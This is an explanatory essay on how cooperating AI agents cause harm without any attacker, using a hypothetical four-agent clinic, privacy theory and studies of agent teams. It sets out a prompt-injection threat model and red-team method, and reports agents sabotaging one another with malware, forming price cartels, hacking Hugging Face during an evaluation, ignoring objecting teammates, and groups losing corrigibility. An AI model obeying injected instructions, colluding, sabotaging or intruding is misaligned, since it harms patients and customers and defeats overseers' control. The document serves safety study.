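# Harm from cooperative AI agents with no adversary present

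## Agents, threat models and red-teaming: the terms needed

A group of AI agents can cause harm during ordinary work, even when there is no attacker and no agent intends harm. The agents may send private data to the wrong place, interfere with one another's work, or build on one another's mistakes. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) reports an example from an audit of healthcare systems. A scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that would have passed any check of the final output, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

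That account involves no attacker. Describing what went wrong requires terms from software and security, and most of the security terms were developed with attackers in mind.

### Agents and their principals

An agent is a language model that plans and uses tools to pursue a goal someone has set. It works in a loop, whereas a chatbot answers a message and waits for the next one. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks this loop into three steps: planning how to make progress, acting with the tools available, and observing the outcome. The agent then repeats the loop and can change its plan based on what happened.

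The model only produces text, so the loop needs other software. A program called a harness turns the text into actions, such as searching a calendar, and returns the results to the model as new text. The harness can also wait for a person's approval before certain actions, and an agent is more autonomous when it has fewer of these pauses. Additional software, called the scaffold, supplies particular tools or a memory. One specification can run as many separate instances, each with its own context (the text available to the model at that moment), so two copies of the same agent can have quite different information.

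A principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that is accountable for what the agent does. Agents that work together may share a principal or each have a different one.

### How agents work in groups

A multi-agent system is two or more agents whose actions depend on one another's messages, files or effects. Ten agents working on unconnected jobs become a multi-agent system if they all start editing the same calendar. Reid and colleagues use "link" for any channel through which one agent affects another, including a formal request between programs, a message in plain English or a file that both can change.

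In one common arrangement, an agent called the orchestrator splits a task into pieces, assigns them to worker agents and combines the results. The workers generally cannot see the full task, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. Commercial coding tools already use this arrangement. Agent Swarm, a feature of the Kimi models, divides a job among up to 300 sub-agents, according to the review of earlier systems in the paper *Avalon-M1* (2026).

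Peers have no orchestrator above them. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers gave 45 agents a virtual machine each (in effect, its own computer), a shared forum, and identical instructions to look for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings on the forum, and a separate arbiter agent ruled on which flaws were real and new. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, considers true multi-agent systems, in which long-lived agents with their own goals deal with each other as peers, to be still at an early stage. The easier and more familiar case is an agent using another like a tool, sending a prompt and getting a response.

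An organisation can also end up with a multi-agent system that nobody designed. For example, the personnel, finance and IT departments might each install an agent at different times, and a new employee then needs something from all three. Each agent keeps its own standing task and contacts the others when the work requires it. Some agents may never exchange messages and instead interact through shared documents and calendars, or through a shared memory, which is a store that several agents read from and write to and that may outlast any one task.

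KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the third quarter found that 25% of organisations had deployed multi-agent systems, up from 6% across the previous two quarters. These are probably big firms, since KPMG's *Quarterly AI Pulse Survey* (2026) for the second quarter drew on 204 US business leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion. Reid and colleagues (2026) consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and startups, and found that many organisations had several agents but few connected them on purpose, outside of coding. Part of the gap may come from how people define "multi-agent system", since a firm with five agents and one shared drive could reasonably say that it has one or that it doesn't.

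### What passes in a handoff

A handoff is the message or file one agent uses to pass work to another. Some toolkits use the word more narrowly. In Docker's documentation page *Handoff Tool*, a handoff transfers the whole conversation, so the second agent continues directly with the user. A different command delegates a sub-task and collects the result. Both are handoffs in the broad sense. The scheduling agent's message about the patient delegated a sub-task.

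When one agent hands work to another, a default setting can determine how much information goes with it. OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a guide to this feature in its toolkit for building agents, explains that the model gets a handoff as a tool it can call, with a name like "transfer_to_refund_agent". When the model calls it, the receiving agent takes over and, by default, can see the entire earlier conversation. To limit what that agent sees, a developer has to set an input filter, a function that takes the history and returns a trimmed version. One ready-made filter, for instance, removes all the tool calls.

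An agent can have good reason to pass on everything it has. Reid and colleagues describe customer-service systems in which a router agent sends a query to a specialist agent along with the full original context, and they note that this leaves little room for miscommunication. The specialist doesn't have to guess what the customer wanted. But the full context also includes whatever the router looked up along the way, whether or not the specialist needs it.

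### A clinic with four agents

A hypothetical but ordinary small clinic runs on four agents, which handle intake, scheduling, billing and a file of shared notes. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) studies whether the good behaviour of single agents carries over to groups. In the software behind the study, researchers specify each agent's model, role, tools, connections and first tasks. For the clinic, it also helps to know who each agent works for.

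| Agent | Principal | May read | May write | Hands off to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | The clinic's front desk | Patients' forms and messages, the medical record, the shared notes | The medical record, the shared notes | Scheduling (a request for a visit); billing (insurance details) |
| Scheduling | The clinic's appointments office | The calendar, the shared notes | The calendar, confirmations to patients, the shared notes | Billing (the date and type of visit) |
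| Billing | An outside company that the clinic pays | The calendar, the shared notes, insurers' rules | Claims to insurers, bills to patients, payment holds in the calendar, the shared notes | Scheduling (whether insurance covers the visit) |
| Notes | The clinic's records office | The medical record, the shared notes | The shared notes, including a summary for each patient | The other three (the summary) |

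Suppose a patient writes that an old cough has come back and asks for a morning appointment. The intake agent opens the patient's medical record, adds the message, asks the scheduling agent for a visit and sends the insurance details to the billing agent. The scheduling agent finds a slot and tells the billing agent the date and type of visit. The billing agent checks the insurer's rules and reports back. If it cannot confirm that the insurance will pay, it puts a hold on the slot, and the scheduling agent may then move the appointment. Otherwise the patient gets a confirmation. Throughout, the agents add remarks to the shared notes. The notes agent condenses these into a summary, which the other three read before they next deal with the patient.

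The four agents have no orchestrator. They all run on the same language model, and their handoffs are free text rather than forms with fixed fields. They are honest in the sense that each pursues the task its principal set, and nobody built or told any of them to deceive. No outsider is attacking the clinic.

The agents can read much more than they need. El Yagoubi and colleagues say a scheduling agent needs the patient's name and appointment preferences, but not the diagnosis history or Social Security number. Consistent with this, the clinic's scheduling agent has no access to the medical record. But both it and the outside company's billing agent can read the shared notes, including anything the intake agent or the notes agent copies there from the record.

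### Threat models

A threat model is a structured account of what could be harmed, from what source, by what path and how badly. Written out for the clinic, with a conventional villain, it might go like this:

- **What is protected:** the patients' medical records.
- **Source:** a thief who wants to sell them, and who can fill in an intake form like anybody else.
- **Path:** the thief writes an instruction into the form, telling any agent that reads it to send recent diagnoses to an outside address. The intake agent copies the text into the shared notes. The billing agent reads it there, takes it for a legitimate request and sends a "bill" full of diagnoses to the thief.
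- **Consequence:** a stranger holds private facts about patients, and cannot be made to forget them.
- **Likelihood:** this depends on how many people try, and on how often the agents obey.

Security specialists call the trick in the third item prompt injection. How much the clinic should spend on prevention depends on the last two items together. A failure tolerable in a system for booking meeting rooms may be unacceptable at the clinic, even if it happens just as often.

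In security work the source of harm is usually an attacker, and the analysis starts there. An attacker looks for the weakest path, so the defender needs to know what access the attacker has and what each kind of access makes possible. A thief who can only submit forms calls for different defences from one who has bribed someone at the billing company.

In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi and colleagues follow the habit by ranking threats by the strength of the adversary, although much of the privacy leakage the benchmark looks for needs no attacker. A strong adversary has a foothold inside the system, perhaps through a compromised tool or control of an agent's role. A weak one can tamper with what the agents retrieve, such as web pages and documents, but has no direct access to the system. The lowest level, "benign", has no adversary, and leaks come from misconfiguration, the software's default behaviour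 or overly helpful models. The opening case would belong at this level.

General risk management offers another way to set out the same material. Reid and colleagues, in their 2026 report, start from a "risk factor", a condition of the deployment that makes failure more likely, such as free-text handoffs. A mechanism turns the risk factor into a failure, and the failure has consequences if nobody contains it. The chain can include an attacker, but no part of it has to be a person, so an analyst can start without naming one.

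### Adversarial red-teaming

Adversarial red-teaming is testing in which people or programs play an attacker and try to make the system fail. The name comes from military exercises, where a red team plays the enemy. The testers choose a type of attacker and use only the access that attacker would have. At the clinic, they might submit 200 intake forms containing hidden instructions in different wordings, then search every outgoing message for medical details. With more access, they could tamper with a tool, plant text in the shared notes or pose as one of the four agents. Posing as an agent exploits the trust between agents and doesn't require breaking the underlying model.

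A red team succeeds when the attacker gets what the attacker wanted, so somebody has to decide beforehand what that is. It might be a payment that the billing agent should have refused, or a calendar wiped clean. For El Yagoubi and colleagues it is data. They count an attack as successful if it extracts at least one sensitive field through any channel, and define the attack success rate as

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{adversarial scenarios in which a sensitive field gets out}}{\text{all adversarial scenarios}}$$

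If 30 of the clinic's 200 forms drew out a protected detail, the rate would be 15%. By design, the measure does not account for severity, so one phone number counts as much as a full medical history. A rate of zero means only that these particular attacks failed.

Reid and colleagues, in their 2025 report, list red-teaming alongside simulation, the study of data from live systems, and comparison with a baseline such as the human process that the agents replace. Testers can also use benign-run testing, in which they run the clinic through an ordinary week of patients, attack nothing, and look for harm in the messages, the notes and the calendar. *AgentLeak* supports both red-teaming and benign-run testing, since half of its 1,000 scenarios contain no adversary. The attack success rate excludes that half.

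## What counts as harm with no adversary, and how safe agents can cause it

Anyone who runs the clinic through an ordinary week and looks for harm has to decide what to count. Some of what goes wrong won't matter to anybody, and some of it will have a familiar cause, such as a thief or a typing error. Harm with no adversary is narrower. An event belongs to it when four conditions hold:

1. Someone suffers a real loss, for instance of privacy, money, time or treatment. A strange message that leaves everybody as well off as before doesn't count.
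2. The inputs are benign. The instructions, documents and tool results may be vague or even wrong, but nobody planted them to cause trouble.
3. No party aims at harm, whether user, operator, outsider or agent. A party aims at harm if it wants the harm for its own sake or picks it as a means to something else.
4. The cause lies in the interaction of agents: in what one passes to another, or in how their separate effects combine.

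A state of the system that could lead to such a loss, but hasn't yet, is a hazard.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what can go wrong among groups of AI agents, uses a rule much like the last condition. It leaves out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system. One practical way to check this is to give the whole job to one agent and see whether the harm disappears. The check is imperfect because one agent that sees the forms, the calendar and the insurers' rules is a different system from four agents that each see a part, although the condition is mostly about that difference.

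### Attack, misuse and other neighbours

Several better-known kinds of harm each fail at least one of the conditions.

| Kind of harm | An example in the clinic | Why it falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | A thief hides an instruction in an intake form and the billing agent obeys it | An outsider aims at harm and plants the input |
| Misuse | The billing company tells its agent to charge insurers for visits that never happened | A principal aims at harm |
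| Scheming | The notes agent pursues a goal that the records office would reject, and hides this | An agent knowingly works against its principal |
| Collusion | The scheduling and billing agents agree in private to steer patients towards dearer visits | The agents choose the patients' loss as a means |
| A lone agent's slip | The scheduling agent writes 8 p.m. for 8 a.m. and the patient finds the door locked | No other agent plays a part |

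The slip is the easiest of these to confuse with harm from interaction, because a slip can lead to such harm. Suppose the notes agent sees that the patient missed the 8 a.m. visit and records a no-show, and the intake agent reads the summary and refuses the patient another visit. The typing error is the same, but most of the harm now comes from two agents acting on what they read.

In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) instead sort harm by the intent of the operator, meaning whoever deploys the agent. When the operator is malicious, they classify the harm by its target: computer systems, individuals, collectives, shared resources or other AI systems. When the operator is benign, they call the harm unintentional and classify it by its source. The agent may misread its goal, the operator may configure it badly, or outside content may redirect it. That last source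 includes prompt injection, so harm done by an agent that a thief has hijacked still counts as unintentional.

This makes sense for the paper's purpose, which is to trace an agent back to the account that runs it. A benign operator won't try to dodge the trace, no matter who wrote the injected text. It would be a poor classification for a threat model, because the defender most needs to know about the thief.

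Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share exactly the same objective, but their actions don't fit together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for any other. Conflict in this sense doesn't require hostility. The scheduling agent and the billing agent are in conflict if one keeps moving an appointment that the other keeps holding, even if their messages are polite. Coordination failure covers both miscoordination and conflict. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition, as in a market.

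Accidental disclosure and propagated error have no obvious place among these three failures. The classification is based on incentives, so it suits agents that get in each other's way better than an agent that shares too much information. Hammond and colleagues cover the spread of errors under "network effects", one of seven risk factors that can produce failures largely regardless of the agents' incentives. The other six are information asymmetries, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Hammond and colleagues also acknowledge that many dangers come from agents' incompetence or vulnerability rather than from the competent pursuit of objectives.

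### Whether plain mistakes should count

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a similar idea in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* for single agents that operate a computer for a user. An "unintended behaviour", in their sense, departs from what the user intended, arises from benign inputs, violates a safety constraint, and is distinct from a general mistake. In their leading example, which involves no attacker, a user asks for a new account with restricted access to a machine. While setting it up, the agent switches on password login for the whole machine, which gives any future intruder an easier way in.

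Jones and colleagues' example of a general mistake is an agent that understands that the user wants to keep a file but clicks Delete instead of Save. They exclude such cases because more capable models will probably click more accurately, and they want safety research to focus on failures that capability alone won't fix. To tell the two kinds of failure apart, they read the agent's written reasoning for signs of deliberate steps towards the harmful outcome. They admit that this text is an imperfect guide to how the model reached its decision.

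This exclusion seems reasonable for one agent, but it shouldn't carry over to groups, most directly because it would leave out propagated error. Whether a wrong date stops at the first message or reaches four sets of records depends on how the agents check one another, and a patient who loses a treatment slot is harmed even if the original error was ordinary. The method for deciding what to exclude also fails for groups, because it relies on finding the harmful plan in an agent's reasoning, and there may be no such plan in any agent's reasoning.

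Better models are also less likely to remove mistakes from a system of models than from a single model. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes an image-captioning program built from three machine-learned models. One detected objects, one wrote candidate sentences, and one picked the best sentence. The program captioned a photo "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", although the photo contained no computer. When researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse. It now described a person wearing glasses and holding the teddy bear, although the photo contained no person. These were small models from the mid-2010s, so the example shows only that improving one part can make the whole system worse, not how often this happens today.

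Jones and colleagues have a point about some cases. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination among agents with identical goals to fade as models get better at communicating, while conflict and collusion may get worse. But a definition of harm shouldn't depend on a forecast. A plain mistake therefore counts if another agent accepts it and that causes the loss, but not if the loss would have happened anyway.

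### Hard cases

Suppose the appointments office tells the scheduling agent to fill every slot by Friday, while the billing company tells its agent to hold every slot without confirmed insurance. Both orders are reasonable, but the agents spend the week undoing each other's work and patients wait. This counts as harm with no adversary because the patients lose time, nobody wanted that, and either agent would have managed without the other. It stops counting once an agent deliberately does damage to reach its goal. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) recalls an Anthropic experiment in which agents with conflicting goals went as far as sabotaging one another with malware. A run like that starts with no adversary, but the agents become adversaries along the way.

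Agents that match prices without being told to are harder to classify. In 2017 many German petrol stations began using software that sets prices from past prices, information about competitors and the weather. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Such programs can learn without instruction that competing less is more profitable, and it is hard to say that a simple program intends to collude. This counts as harm with no adversary if neither the sellers nor their agents set out to overcharge, because drivers lose money, the inputs are ordinary market data, and a single seller's program could not have caused the loss alone. An agent that writes to a rival to propose a minimum price is excluded because it has chosen the customers' loss as a means. The same applies to the Claude agents that, as Anderson mentions, formed cartels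 in a test where agents compete to make money.

A leak may not be exploited until later. Suppose the notes agent, at the intake agent's request, copies a diagnosis into a folder that anyone on the internet can open, and a thief finds it three months later. The theft is an attack, but the copy is a hazard from the day it appears and belongs to harm with no adversary. A copy in the billing company's files would belong there too. In that case there is already a loss, because an outside firm holds a diagnosis it should not have, whether or not it ever misuses it. If the clinic records only the theft, it will secure the folder but won't stop the agents from copying diagnoses where they shouldn't.

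A case can still fit the definition when the user was careless, because a careless user doesn't intend harm. Jones and colleagues point out that an instruction guaranteed to match a user's intent would have to list every relevant rule and expectation, which nobody can do. Excluding every case with a gap in the instructions would therefore leave hardly any. The definition does require that other agents be involved. Chocron and colleagues describe a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends a website millions of queries an hour, which falls outside the definition because the agent is misbehaving by itself. The definition would cover a case in which a receptionist types "get this patient's paperwork to everyone who needs it", the intake agent sends the full file to billing, and the billing agent forwards it to the insurer, assuming that intake has already removed anything private.

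A group might also behave as if it had a harmful goal that none of its members has. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation programs on a social network that each try to increase engagement or filter out unwanted content, and that together shift users' political views in one direction. This would also count as harm with no adversary, because calling the shift the group's "goal" is a way to predict what the group will do, and no additional party wants it. The case is still speculative, since in 2025 they knew of no example of such collective agency among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

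In 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated to hack the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. No operator wanted the intrusion, but the incident falls outside the definition because the agents chose the intrusion as a means to an end.

### Why the safety of each agent doesn't guarantee the safety of all

It may still seem odd that agents could each behave well and do harm together. The argument that they can has three premises.

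1. Each agent is safe by a test on its own actions. The test takes into account what the agent's task was, what it could see and what it did.
2. Whether harm occurs depends on the joint state, meaning everything that the agents' actions have produced between them, including who can now read what.
3. Some combination of actions that all pass their tests produces a harmful joint state.

It follows that the safety of each agent does not entail the safety of all of them.

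The first premise is a fair description of current practice. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers test AI systems in isolation. By August 2026, Anderson could find only two exceptions in system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models: some basic multi-agent tests for Anthropic's Opus 5, and the money-making contest. The second premise is easy to accept for most harms in the clinic. When two patients arrive for the same slot, the problem comes from the two bookings together, and neither is wrong on its own. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, but one example is enough to prove the conclusion because it only denies a guarantee.

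Call the actions of two agents $a_1$ and $a_2$, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the sets of actions that their tests permit. Let $f(a_1, a_2)$ be the joint state that results, and $H$ the set of harmful states. The claim is that

$$a_1 \in P_1 \ \text{ and } \ a_2 \in P_2 \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad f(a_1, a_2) \notin H$$

The clinic tests that the intake agent never writes a patient's name beside a diagnosis in the shared notes, and that the scheduling agent never writes medical information in the calendar. Patient number 4417, Ana Okafor, has HIV. The intake agent writes in the notes, "4417: HIV positive, allow a long visit", which is useful and contains no name. The scheduling agent writes in the calendar, "Tuesday 9:00, 4417, Ana Okafor", which contains nothing medical. The outside company's billing agent can read both entries, so it can use the patient number to connect Okafor's name to her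 diagnosis.

| | Calendar has no entry | Calendar links the number to the name |
|---|---|---|
| **Notes have no entry** | The company learns nothing | The company learns that Okafor has a visit |
| **Notes link the number to the diagnosis** | The company learns that some patient has HIV | The company learns that Okafor has HIV |

Both agents pass their tests in all four cells, and the harm occurs only in the bottom right-hand cell. This proves the claim. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this harm, because the system can never reach that cell with the other agent switched off.

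A better test could stop the scheduling agent from writing down a name whenever the notes hold a diagnosis under the same number, but it would have to check the notes, so it would no longer test only the agent's own actions. Banning patient numbers from the notes would also work, but someone would have to look at the two agents together first to know that the ban was needed. Some local rules do prevent harm, since agents that never do anything would pass any test and harm nobody. The argument shows only that passing separate tests doesn't guarantee that agents are safe together, and it leaves open how often this matters.

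Hammond and colleagues make the same point about alignment, by which they mean only that an agent acts on its principal's wishes. Capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can still cause disastrous outcomes. In a small experiment, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull over to the left. Before this training, pairs of models failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes. Afterwards, they failed in 31 of 40 because they didn't clear a path. Each model had learned its own country's rule correctly, so a stronger model than GPT-3.5, which has been obsolete for years, would pull over to the same side if it followed the rule. Letting the models communicate first would probably help more than making them more intelligent.

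Other safety properties can be lost in the same way. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents can fail to be corrigible even when each agent in it is. Corrigible means roughly that an agent accepts correction and shutdown.

### An older version of the problem: telephone features

Telephone engineers ran into this problem decades ago. From the 1960s, computer-controlled exchanges let companies add features such as call forwarding, and the features began to interfere with one another. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, examined eight common features and found 37 documented interactions across 20 of the 28 possible pairs. For instance, Call Waiting and Three-Way Calling both relied on a quick press of the hook. If a user was talking to a friend while a second caller waited, the press could reasonably mean "switch to the other caller"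 or "join us all together". The network usually dealt with this by turning off one of the features. Griffeth stressed that such trouble can arise even when the telephone and every feature on it are well designed.

Some of the failures look a lot like those of AI agents, though they come from simple programs with no AI in them. *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (Zave, 1999) describes a man who corresponds anonymously through a forwarding service. His automatic holiday reply answers from his real address and reveals who he is. In another example, two colleagues each activate a feature that waits until both their phones are free and then connects them. Both features fire at the same moment, block each other, wait and try again indefinitely. In a third, a conference server rings a woman whose phone service plays "please wait while I locate Alice for you". The server treats the recording as a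 person, prompts it for a PIN and eventually disconnects. The first example is an accidental disclosure, the second a coordination failure and the third a propagated error.

The engineers also found that people could not always agree on what the right joint behaviour was. Zave (1995), in *Secrets of call forwarding*, discusses a parent who blocks calls from the family phone to a certain number. The child then calls a friend who has set up forwarding to that number. Both features have clear descriptions, but neither description determines whether the call should go through. Zave thought such questions had no right answer as experts usually posed them, and suggested asking what people use each feature for. Since blocking a number expresses distrust, Zave would stop the call. The clinic has the same problem if nobody has decided whether a billing hold outranks a confirmed appointment.

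*Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014) formally defines the worst case. Two features conflict if each can be added to a system alone, but once the first is in place, no system can also satisfy the second. Finding an interaction in advance is harder than defining it. *Feature-Aware Verification* (2011) gives the example of an email program in which one team's encryption feature clashes with a forwarding feature developed independently. It reports the view that detecting such clashes from each feature's own description is an open problem. The number of combinations adds to the difficulty. Eight features have only 28 pairs, but problems can also come from three or more features together, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of features.

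The comparison with telephone features has limits. Some interactions are useful, and Zave complained that most of the literature assumed otherwise. In one of Zave's examples, a doctor phones a patient from home using a professional number. If the patient calls back later, a second feature finds the doctor wherever they are. Agents could also do better than telephone features because they can notice a clash and discuss it. If they share a goal, one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. But Hammond and colleagues point out that agents first need to know when there is something to coordinate, and in the HIV diagnosis example neither agent has any reason to think there is.

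### When safety does compose

Engineers build large systems from separate parts all the time, so safety must compose under some conditions. The usual approach is to give each part a contract with two halves: an assumption $A_i$ about what it will receive from the others, and a guarantee $G_i$ about what it will do as long as the assumption holds. The whole is then safe if the other parts' guarantees secure each part's assumption, and if all the guarantees together exclude harm:

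$$\bigwedge_{j \neq i} G_j \Rightarrow A_i \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad\qquad G_1 \wedge \dots \wedge G_n \Rightarrow \text{no harm}$$

Circularity is a risk, because two agents that each behave well only if the other does could both misbehave. The usual solution is to reason step by step in time. If every guarantee holds at the start, and each agent keeps its guarantee at the next step whenever the others have kept theirs up to now, then all the guarantees hold throughout.

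In the clinic, the intake agent could guarantee that it never puts a diagnosis in the shared notes under any name or number. The scheduling agent could assume this and guarantee that it adds only names, numbers and times. Together, those two agents could then no longer reveal to the billing company who has HIV. But the protection fails if any agent that writes to the shared notes has no contract, so the notes agent, which also reads medical records and writes there, needs the same guarantee.

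Kästner and colleagues illustrate the favourable case with tax software. One part computes income, another computes deductions and a third writes the return. Each part has a specification that makes its output either right or wrong for any input, so if the return is wrong, engineers can find the faulty part. Fixing that part never makes the whole less correct, although it may expose another error that the first had hidden. Machine-learned parts don't come with such specifications. People often use machine learning because they can't write down what a correct answer is, and they judge a model by how often it does well. A part that is right 95% of the time has no strict guarantee of correctness.

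Even highly reliable handoffs can produce frequent failures over a whole case. If each handoff meets its contract 99% of the time and a patient's case takes 20 handoffs, the chance that all 20 do so is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. Nearly one case in five would contain a breach. This assumes that breaches are independent, which is doubtful when all the agents run on the same model and may misread the same sentence in the same way.

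Free text adds its own difficulties. A program can check that a form field contains a date and reject anything else, but it can't as easily check that a paragraph contains nothing from which a reader could infer a diagnosis. Using another language model to check the paragraph doesn't provide a strict guarantee either. Two agents may also understand the same words differently. "Cleared for Tuesday" could mean that the insurer will pay, that the doctor is free or that the patient is well enough to come. Much of what an agent assumes is also never written down, because nobody thought of it as an assumption. For example, the billing agent that forwarded a full file to the insurer relied on a guarantee the intake agent had never made.

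Kästner and colleagues warn against overstating the contrast with ordinary software. Most of its specifications are informal too, and engineers work out what a part should do when a problem comes up. Some systems can't be divided cleanly into parts at all. A heater, a ceiling fan and an automatic window each follow simple rules, but they affect one another through the air in the room. As the software researcher Michael Jackson put it, "the physical world has no compositionality." So agents that communicate in free text have a severe form of a problem that ordinary software already has. A clinic can reduce the problem by replacing some paragraphs with fixed fields, or by having an ordinary program block diagnosis codes from entering the notes.

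### The same model alone and in a team

The composition argument shows that a group can be less safe than its members, but not whether real groups are. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to a single model and to a team of agents that ran on that model and had different roles and a common goal.

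In ten of the tasks, the agents wrote a consultant's proposal, for example on how to raise a regional bank's profits. Each of these tasks was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In the other two tasks, the agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, using data in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. In the main experiment, nobody told the agents to ignore ethics. A grading model scored the proposals against principles from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave. For the software, the researchers counted false articles and missed sepsis cases.

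With Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, the teams did better than a single agent on the business goals and worse on ethics. The single agent led by 2.92 points on the seven-point ethics scale for proposals. Part of that lead came from the single agent declining the job more often, which earned a perfect score, but the lead was still 2.27 without refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also scored the teams lower, at an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for the single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had chosen tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and no client carried out the proposals. The result therefore describes hazards in situations likely to produce them and doesn't measure how often harm occurs in everyday use.

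The failures inside the teams look like missing contracts between agents. When a manager agent split up the task, constraints it left out of the sub-tasks tended to be lost. Agents with a broad role raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches just did their assigned work. In the consultancies, some agents ignored colleagues who objected and then dropped them from later emails. In one software run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation and asked a second agent for approval. The second agent had built a more balanced algorithm but still approved the proposal. This kind of review may even do harm if each agent assumes that another is handling the ethics.

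The researchers sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with various hierarchies and patterns of contact, and found that the shape of the team had only small effects. The choice of model mattered much more. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap between the team and the single agent, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed none. This is weak reassurance, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements and GPT-5-mini struggled to send its emails in the right format.

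Claude Opus 4.5, released three months after Opus 4.1, gives the most useful comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancies, and the gap in the sepsis task shrank from 0.154 to 0.007. In the news task, the single agent and the team both improved by about 0.21, so the gap stayed at 0.142. Testing only the single Opus 4.5 agent would have given a roughly accurate picture of the team in two of the three settings.

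## Accidental disclosure between cooperating agents

Researchers have also compared single agents with teams on privacy, and the result depends on where they look for leaks. Accidental disclosure happens when well-meant sharing gives information to someone who should not have it. At the clinic, this could be a diagnosis included in a booking request, or one patient's treatment mentioned in a message to another patient. Agents have to share some information to do their jobs, so deciding which sharing is wrong takes some theory.

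### When sharing is a breach

Contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004, is the view that a flow of information breaches privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting it came from. A flow has a sender, a recipient, a subject (the person the information is about), a type of information, and terms of transmission, such as "in confidence" or "only to process a claim". When a patient, Ana Okafor, tells a clinic about an HIV diagnosis, Okafor is both sender and subject, the clinic is the recipient, and the terms are that staff will use the diagnosis for treatment. If the clinic's intake agent forwards the diagnosis to a billing company, the subject and the type of information stay the same, but the sender, the recipient and probably the terms change, and Okafor has good reason to object.

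On this view, whether a fact is private depends on the context in which it is shared. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's medical appointment. The employee may properly tell the personnel department about it, but it shouldn't come up when a colleague asks whether the employee is free for a meeting. A list of forbidden words can't distinguish these two cases.

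People also disagree about the norms. Human annotators who checked the labels in Gupta and colleagues' test agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a fact was appropriate for the task, and with 80.6% of those on who could see it. Some of the "leaks" in any such test are therefore cases where reasonable people disagree.

Data minimisation is a simpler rule than contextual integrity, and requires an agent to share only what the task needs. El Yagoubi and colleagues point to versions of it in European data protection law, the US health privacy law HIPAA and Quebec's Law 25. The two rules usually agree, but an agent can break one while following the other. If the scheduling agent tells the billing agent the hour of a visit when the date would do, it breaks data minimisation but probably doesn't violate any norm the patient cares about. If the billing agent needs a diagnosis to spot a duplicate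 claim, but the clinic promised never to pass diagnoses on, sharing it satisfies data minimisation but breaches contextual integrity.

### Too much context in a handoff

Suppose the patient with the returning cough also takes antidepressants.

1. The intake agent opens the medical record to add the patient's message. The whole record is now in its context.
2. It asks the scheduling agent for a visit. It doesn't know exactly what the scheduling agent will find useful, so it writes, "Returning cough, ex-smoker, on medication for depression, would like a morning appointment."
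3. The scheduling agent needed only a name, a length of visit and the preference for mornings. It finds a slot. When it tells the billing agent the date and type of visit, it pastes in the intake agent's sentence as background.
4. The billing agent works for an outside company, which now holds a fact about the patient's mental health.
5. The patient gets a confirmation that reads "Tuesday, 9:00" and nothing else.

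Every statement in this chain is true, and no agent disobeyed an instruction. Someone who checked only the confirmation would find nothing wrong. A program that searched the messages for diagnosis codes would probably miss the leak too. El Yagoubi and colleagues caught 82% of the leaks they detected only by having a language model read the text, typically because an agent had paraphrased a fact instead of quoting it.

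Their formal test for a leak starts from a "vault" $\mathcal{V}$ of sensitive fields and a smaller allowed set $\mathcal{A}$, which holds the fields that the task really requires. Two experts from the relevant profession chose the allowed set for each scenario. A leak occurs when

$$\exists\, v \in \mathcal{V} \setminus \mathcal{A},\ \exists\, C_j : \quad \mathrm{sim}\big(v, \mathrm{content}(C_j)\big) > \tau$$

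The formula is satisfied when some field $v$ outside the allowed set appears in some channel $C_j$, such as a message or a memory entry. The field need not appear word for word, as long as its similarity score passes a threshold $\tau$ of 0.72. The median scenario has 29 fields in the vault and 3 in the allowed set. The formula has no term for the recipient, so it tests data minimisation more than contextual integrity, although the allowed set can vary by channel.

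The study tested five models on 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work, once with a single agent and once with a pair in which one agent coordinated the other. This produced 4,979 usable traces (records of complete runs). Results for the benign half of the scenarios are available separately.

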